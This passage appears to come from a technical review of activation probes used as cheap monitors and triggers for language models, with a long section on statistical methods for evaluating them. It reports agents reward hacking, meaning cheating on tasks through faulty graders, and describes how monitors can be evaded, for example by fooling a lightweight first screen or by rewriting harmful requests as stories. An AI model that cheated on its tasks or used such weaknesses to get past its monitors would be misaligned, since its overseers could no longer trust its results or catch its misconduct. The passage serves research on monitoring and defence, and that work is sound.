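| Probe on the average activation | 0.1 | Below the smallest classifier (cost 0.6) |
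| Probe with a running average | 0.1 | Between classifiers costing 2 and 9 |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25 | Similar to a classifier costing 25 |

Using either a probe with a running average or the retrained layer to screen prompts for the largest classifier cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. If 4 per cent more compute is acceptable, the retrained layer is a clearly better detector than a probe, so a probe is not always the best way to reuse a model's computation.

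Anthropic's researchers warned that nobody had attacked these detectors directly. The people who wrote the adversarial test prompts were attacking other models and did not know about the probes. A cascade also gives attackers a new target, since a prompt that fools the lightweight first screen never reaches the strong classifier. The researchers added that longer training might have improved the small classifiers and so narrowed the probes' advantage.

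Anthropic did run such attacks on the later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where a linear probe screens every exchange and a second stage combines a probe with a language-model classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic and used a fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that checks every exchange.

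It also used an eighth of the compute of an older cascade made of two language models, and this comparison is a better measure of what the probes contributed. The first stage of the older cascade used 77 per cent of its compute, so replacing that stage with a probe that used no compute would reduce the total by a factor of about 4.3. The rest of the eightfold saving must have come from the second stage using less compute, for instance because the probe passed on fewer exchanges.

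### When the inputs get longer

A probe can become almost useless when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The last column below shows the weighted error over all their test sets, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack.

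| Classifier | Long attacks missed (%) | Ordinary long prompts flagged (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 0.0 | 44.0 | 21.93 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
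| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

A 100-token request makes up about 0.01 per cent of a 900,000-token prompt, so averaging over the whole prompt hides it. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens still outweigh the few that matter. Taking only the highest-scoring token avoids this, but a longer prompt has more tokens that might score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less effect. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

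Kramár and colleagues then paired the selected probe with a prompted Gemini model. The probe decided the cases where its score was very high or very low, and the language model decided the rest. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. The pairing could also achieve a lower error than Flash with about a fiftieth of the compute. The size of the reduction in error is uncertain, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap and because they drew the curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, but the saving in compute is much clearer.

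The experiments informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, but they covered only users' prompts, not Gemini's answers. Determined attackers also remained a problem. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them and Flash missed 21 per cent.

A cascade can also use more compute when its inputs change. In one of Gao's tests, an agent read tool results that contained injected instructions. A threshold set to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10 per cent gave a rate of 19 per cent on new tasks. If that happened in the first stage of a cascade, the second stage would use nearly twice as much compute as planned.

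The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam shows how much the ranking depends on the kind of text. They trained it on about a million labelled passages from agents' transcripts, and set each monitor's threshold to flag about 5 per cent of harmless transcripts. On new transcripts, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7 per cent. The probe had an advantage because the same process produced the labels used to train it and to score it, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one attempt per passage.

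On single requests without an agent, three prompted language models, including Kimi K3, did better than the probe at false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. The probe also flagged 0.56 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, compared with 0.03 per cent for Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 classified whole sessions instead of monitoring them continuously. For a service that handles both agents and single questions, the probe would therefore be safer as a first filter than as the only monitor.

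### Reward hacking, where most runs are bad

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a faulty grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, across three open-weight models and three benchmarks for agents. Goodfire found a direction in the activations that accompanies cheating, and built probes to detect it. It reports that the probes caught cases missed by language models that monitored the agent's written reasoning.

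This supports using a probe alongside a text monitor, but not necessarily replacing the monitor, which may catch cases the probe misses. A cascade would also save little here, because if half of all runs are bad and the probe catches 95 per cent of them, at least 47.5 per cent of runs go on to the second stage. Instead, the probe would have to trigger an action by itself, such as pausing the run.

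Goodfire also suggests using the probes to find faulty training tasks that encourage cheating. Individual errors matter less here because one can average the scores over many runs of the same task. Goodfire is still researching whether these measures reduce cheating.

Pausing a run requires better timing, which activations alone may not provide. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in versions of a household simulation and an online shop that offer ways to cheat. A high reward-hacking score in the activations did not necessarily mean that the agent was about to cheat. Adding the entropy of the agent's output and features of the current decision improved predictions of its next step. An agent may be inclined to cheat when it has no opportunity, and a record of its situation can show that it has none. The best low-compute trigger may therefore combine a probe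 with a few facts that any text monitor could read.

### Does the advantage last?

Developers can keep the same text monitor when they update the model it monitors, but a probe may no longer work because its weights were fitted to the old model's activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two models, applied them without retraining to updated versions of those models, and counted how often the AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

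| Update | Large drops (%) |
|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing numbers less precisely) | 1.9 |
| LoRA fine-tuning (training small added matrices) | 43.3 |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | 53.8 |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any new labels, repaired all 111 stale probes that needed repair in Duan's study.

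Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested probes on one model as it was trained further. The prompt paired names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task, which a probe read from the activations. During reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted once at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each stage recovered about half of that loss, with accuracy falling only to 0.792. The remaining drop may mean that the information itself became harder to read, although this is a single training run.

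Refitting adds a fixed cost to every update:

cost per conversation = (refitting and retesting) / (conversations until the next update) + c₁ + (share passed on)·c₂

In the worked example, the probe saves about $9,500 per million conversations compared with checking everything. With a million conversations between updates, the probe is worth keeping only if refitting and retesting it cost less than about $9,500. That limit falls to about $2,100 if simple text rules could do the same screening.

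The labels needed to refit a probe may be easy to collect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are usually easy to collect, raised the AUROC of the better probes by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of each. Retesting needs more positive examples, because ten are far too few to measure how often the new probe misses them.

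Using output probabilities may take even less compute than using a probe, because the model calculates them anyway. Ravulapalli and Chadha examined six models that had to track a variable through a Python program. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe often recovered the right one, at 5.8 to 9.3 times the rate of guessing among the values present. But the probe never beat the model's *logits*, the scores that the model converts into output probabilities.

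The logits can show which answer is right even when the model's top choice is wrong. Suppose the answer is A or B, and the model always gives A a logit of 0. It gives B a logit of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model answers A every time, yet anyone who reads the logit for B can tell which answer is correct. A probe that also identifies the right answer every time is more accurate than the model's stated answer, but it provides no information about the right answer beyond what the logits already provide.

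## How should the full comparison be run, and how many cases does it need?

If a probe looks useful, an experimenter still has to compare the whole system with the best system that doesn't use the probe. In the protocol described here, a model solves maths problems, and a program can prompt the model at most once per problem to check its solution and try again.

### The steps in order

1. Choose one main outcome. Here it is the share of problems with a correct final answer, and unfinished answers count as wrong.
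2. Set the budget. Suppose the program may generate 25 per cent more tokens than the model would alone, which pays for retries on about a quarter of the problems. Extra samples or a judge's reasoning come out of the same budget.
3. Set the smallest gain worth having, for example 1 point over the best policy without the probe. One way to choose it is to estimate what the cost of building and maintaining the probe would gain if spent on something else.
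4. List the rivals: no retries, random retries, retries of the longest solutions, and triggers that use output probabilities, a trained text classifier or a prompted judge. Include an oracle to show how much a perfect trigger would gain.
5. Divide the problems into three sets, keeping all solutions to a problem together. Fit the probe and the text classifier on the first set, choose layers, thresholds and prompts on the second, and leave the third for the final test.
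6. Tune each rival over as many settings as the probe. Then freeze one version of each and write down the comparisons to make.
7. Generate one first solution to each test problem, and save its text, output probabilities and activations. Continue from the end of that solution twice, once with the instruction to retry and once with a new attempt but no instruction.
8. Score every trigger on these saved results.
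9. For each policy, report the share correct, the numbers rescued and broken, the firing rate, the tokens used, and side effects such as unfinished answers. If the action is steering, also measure unrelated abilities.

A probe method should be compared with baselines that use a similar amount of compute. When Goel and colleagues sampled several next steps and used a probe to choose among them, inference took about ten times as much compute. The fair baseline for that method is a majority vote over about ten solutions, rather than a single ordinary run.

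*Legible Failures* (2026) separates tuning from testing. It tests whether models can recall which items a prompt has paired together, and pushes the activation only when a probe disagrees with the model's answer. The researchers chose the layer using only validation cases, so the accuracy gain on all eight models does not come from picking the layer that happened to do best on the test.

Two checks show whether the experiment can measure what it is meant to. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compares two samples from the same model, where the difference should be zero, and then measures changes of known strength. For the maths model, the experimenter can do the first check by scoring one trigger on two separate sets of retries, and the second by weakening the oracle so that it fires on 60 per cent of failing runs and 10 per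 cent of good ones. With the failure, rescue and break rates of the earlier worked example, this weakened oracle should gain 1.6 points. If the experiment cannot detect that gain, it cannot be expected to detect a similar one from the probe.

### The same prefixes and the same random draws

In this design, every trigger chooses between the same two results for each problem. The outcomes of two triggers can differ only on problems where just one of them fires and the retry changes the result. If each trigger had its own retries, their outcomes would also differ by chance on problems where they made the same decision.

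Sadeghi and Becker reused saved answers in this way to compare steering gates at different thresholds. They also ran one gate in full, and for Qwen the reconstructed results matched that run on 99.65 per cent of questions. The results differed on about 14 questions, roughly as many as the side effects they were counting, so a final check of rare side effects should run the actual policy.

Saved results are not enough if the program can interrupt several times, but the experimenter can still start every policy from the same prefix and reuse the random numbers that select tokens, as Yang and colleagues did. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, prove that sharing these numbers leaves the expected difference between two models unchanged. For scores A and B,

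variance of A − B with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of A and B under shared draws

Using the same random draws for both models reduces noise in the comparison whenever the models tend to succeed on the same draws. On standard benchmarks, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75 per cent. The benefit is probably smaller for policies whose texts diverge early, because the same random number then selects from different sets of likely tokens.

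The sampling rule must also stay the same. The triage study, *Interpretability without actionability*, sampled the baseline answers at random but always took the most likely token when steering with vectors. That difference alone could account for the few answers that changed at steering strength 1.

### Testing rescued against broken

Let b be the number of problems that the probe's policy gets right and its rival gets wrong, and c the number for which the reverse is true. With n problems, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. Problems on which both policies succeed or both fail do not affect it. *McNemar's test* checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

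z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of this test for comparing language models.

When counts are small, the versions of the test can give different results. The exact version calculates p, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both directions were equally likely. The *mid-p* version subtracts the probability of the observed split from p. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios. The exact test was too cautious, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.7 per cent where 5 was allowed. The mid-p rate came closer to 5 per cent without exceeding it, while the rate for the z formula sometimes exceeded it slightly.

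Compared with no intervention, three results from earlier sections give these p-values:

| Intervention | Rescued | Broken | p from z | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample several next steps, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Redo the previous step, Qwen2.5-3B | 21 | 16 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Triage vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Goel and colleagues describe the first repair as the only one that doesn't break right answers on Llama. But if 15 of the traces were right beforehand, a repair that breaks 18 per cent of right answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of breaking none. The triage vector's result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test compares the vector with no steering rather than with a random direction.

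A small net difference can hide many changes in both directions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems, averaging over five versions of each. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5 per cent from wrong to right.

The comparison should also report the rescue rate and its denominator separately for each dataset. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports a pooled repair rate of 23.4 per cent for one group of agent failures. A single retrieval benchmark supplied 85 per cent of those failures, so the pooled rate gives little information about the other benchmarks.

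### Resampling problems instead of runs

McNemar's test needs one result per problem from each policy. If there are several runs per problem, experimenters can average them and compute a confidence interval by *bootstrapping* over problems. With 100 test problems, they draw 100 at random with replacement, keep all of each drawn problem's runs under both policies, and recalculate the difference between the policies. They repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of these differences is the 95 per cent confidence interval.

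Treating every run as independent can make a weak result look decisive. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 continuations per prefix on 100 problems, so each policy had at least 12,800 results. If these were independent, the confidence interval for the 2.67-point gain from the probe's ranking would extend at most 1.2 points either side and exclude zero. Resampling by problem widens the interval to about 3.5 points either side, so it includes zero.

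Related problems should also stay together in resampling. Kaplan asks each question in six paraphrases and resamples whole questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on one reading test where many questions share a passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

More runs per problem reduce only the noise from sampling answers. In a worked example, Miller shows that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, because the noise from the choice of questions would remain. Extra runs can still be worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, sampling usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding benchmark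 with 164 problems, comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduced the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### Correcting for many layers, strengths and thresholds

If an experimenter tests 32 layers at 10 strengths each and no setting has any effect, about 16 of the 320 results will still be significant at the 5 per cent level. Choosing the layer and strength on a separate set of problems avoids this, because only one setting is then used in the final test.

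An experimenter who wants to report every setting can use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/320 = 0.00016. This is too strict when neighbouring layers give nearly the same results. A permutation test accounts for that similarity. For each problem, the experimenter randomly decides whether to swap the probe's and baseline's results, applying the same decision at every setting, and then records the probe's largest lead at any setting. After many repetitions, the probe's largest real lead is significant if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled runs produce a lead at least as large.

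Whether to correct for multiple comparisons also depends on the claim. No correction is needed to claim that a probe beats *every* baseline, because the probe has to pass every test. But the experimenter does need to correct for the number of tests when claiming that the probe helps on *at least one* of several models or tasks. The repair that rescued four traces and broke none was one of nine combinations of repair and model, so its p-value would have to be below 0.05/9, or 0.0056. All three versions of the test give p-values well above that.

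Correcting for false discoveries guards against chance findings, but a result that survives the correction can still be useless for control. In the triage study, the autoencoder features that had no effect on the answers came from a set of 3,695 that had passed such a correction.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies established methods to paired evaluations with repeated answers, so experimenters do not have to write these analyses themselves.

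### Two sample sizes

For a two-sided test at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists), Miller's formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ² ≈ 7.85 × s² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and s is the standard deviation across problems of the difference between the two policies' scores.

The first calculation uses the test by Yang and colleagues. With 100 problems, the interval for the probe's lead over ordinary sampling had a half-width of 3.84 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so s is 3.84/1.96 × √100, or 19.6 points. To resolve the 2.67-point difference with the same spread takes

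n = 7.85 × 19.6² / 2.67² ≈ 420 problems

The interval for the 2.67-point difference itself was slightly narrower, which would lower the number of problems needed to about 350. With 100 problems, the experiment had roughly a 30 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

Planning for the smallest gain worth having is safer than planning for the gain seen in a first experiment, which may be too high by chance. With the same spread, resolving a gain of 1.5 points takes about 1,300 problems.

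The second calculation compares the probe with the text monitor in the earlier worked example, where the probe led by 0.6 points. Suppose the outcomes under the two triggers differ on 3 per cent of runs. In 1,000 runs, the probe's policy would then succeed alone on 18 and the monitor's on 12. When each outcome is simply right or wrong, s² is close to the share of runs on which the outcomes differ, as Kübler and colleagues show. So

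n = 7.85 × 0.03 / 0.006² ≈ 6,500 problems

If the triggers used separate retries and their outcomes differed on 15 per cent of runs, the number of cases needed would rise to about 33,000. Testing the triggers on separate sets of problems would take about 61,000 cases per trigger.

This comparison needs retries only on problems where one trigger fires and the other does not, so the experimenter can score the first solutions to all 6,500 problems with both triggers before generating any retries. If the triggers differ on 10 per cent of problems, 650 need retries. Measuring the total gain from either trigger would still require retries wherever that trigger fires.

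### When an interval includes zero

If an interval includes zero, the experiment has not established a difference. The interval may also include gains large enough to matter, as it does for the probe's ranking in the test by Yang and colleagues.

The triage study draws too strong a conclusion from a similar result. It describes steering with hazard concepts as "indistinguishable from random perturbation" because a McNemar test on 132 cases gave p = 0.84. If the two conditions disagreed on 40 per cent of those cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in detection rates would extend about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate.

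Showing that a probe adds nothing worthwhile requires an *equivalence test*. The experimenter sets a margin m before seeing the results, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of m or more and one to rule out a loss of m or more. At the 5 per cent level, both tests succeed if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gain lies entirely between −m and +m.

Often one of the tests is enough. An upper end of the interval below m is enough to conclude that the probe's gain is too small to matter. If the reason for using a probe is that it needs less compute than a text monitor, only the lower end has to be checked, and it must be above −m.

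With a smallest worthwhile gain of 1 point, the possible results look like this:

| 90% interval for the probe's gain (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1.2 to 3.0 | The probe gives a worthwhile gain |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | The probe helps, but too little to matter |
| −0.7 to 0.6 | Any gain or loss is smaller than 1 point |
| −0.3 to 5.6 | The experiment is too small to decide |

The last row is approximately the 90 per cent interval for the result of Yang and colleagues. The second row, a statistically clear effect smaller than the margin, becomes more likely as experiments grow. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that its own data has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. Subhnil and colleagues found that their correctness probe beat the text features by a statistically clear amount, but by less than their preset margin of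 0.05.

Experimenters have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always choose one wide enough to fit them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its bounds from its data, so it claims only that they rule out larger effects, and it treats a result with a very wide bound as inconclusive. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) does set one when comparing linear probes with small neural networks. Its margin is 0.03, twice the variation it tolerates among its best three layers.

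Equivalence tests also need large samples. Suppose two triggers are equally good, their outcomes differ on 3 per cent of runs, and the margin is 1 point. Ruling out both a gain and a loss of that size with 80 per cent power takes

n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × 0.03 / 0.01² ≈ 2,600 problems

Singh's published tables use 0.84 instead of 1.28. Each one-sided test then has 80 per cent power, but the chance that both succeed is only 60 per cent, so the numbers of cases in the tables are more than a quarter too low.

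Ruling out only a gain does use 0.84, and takes about 1,900 problems. If the true gain is 0.6 points, however, ruling out a gain of 1 point takes about 11,600 problems, because the true gain is only 0.4 points below the margin.

### What each claim requires

| Claim about the probe | Baseline | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| It reads real information | Shuffled labels; length; word counts | AUROC on new problems |
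| It adds to a text monitor | The monitor's score alone, then with output probabilities | Improvement in held-out predictions when the probe's score is added |
| It detects a failing attempt, not just a hard problem | A score for the problem's difficulty | AUROC among attempts at the same problem |
| It predicts which runs a retry would help | A failure probe; output probabilities | Success with and without a retry on the same runs |
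| It gives early warning | A text rule; an alarm at a fixed token count | Lead time, with equal shares of clean runs flagged |
| It is a good trigger | Never; always; random at the same rate; text monitor | Rescued minus broken at equal cost, with the same action |
| It is a good gate for steering | Constant steering at its best strength; random gate; text gate | Target behaviour at equal side effects |
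| Its direction changes behaviour | Many random and unrelated directions of equal length | Change in behaviour, at each direction's best layer and strength |
| Steering along it beats prompting, or adds to it | A tuned prompt, alone and with steering | Target behaviour and quality at equal cost |
| Its direction changes the judgement, not the wording | The same push with the answer labels swapped | Half the difference between the two changes in log-odds |
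| The model relies on its direction | Removal of random directions | Loss of the behaviour, with unrelated abilities intact |
| It saves money | The text monitor alone; a cheap text screen | Total cost, including refitting, at equal recall and false alarms |
| It adds nothing worthwhile | The best policy without the probe | Upper end of the 90% interval below the preset smallest gain |
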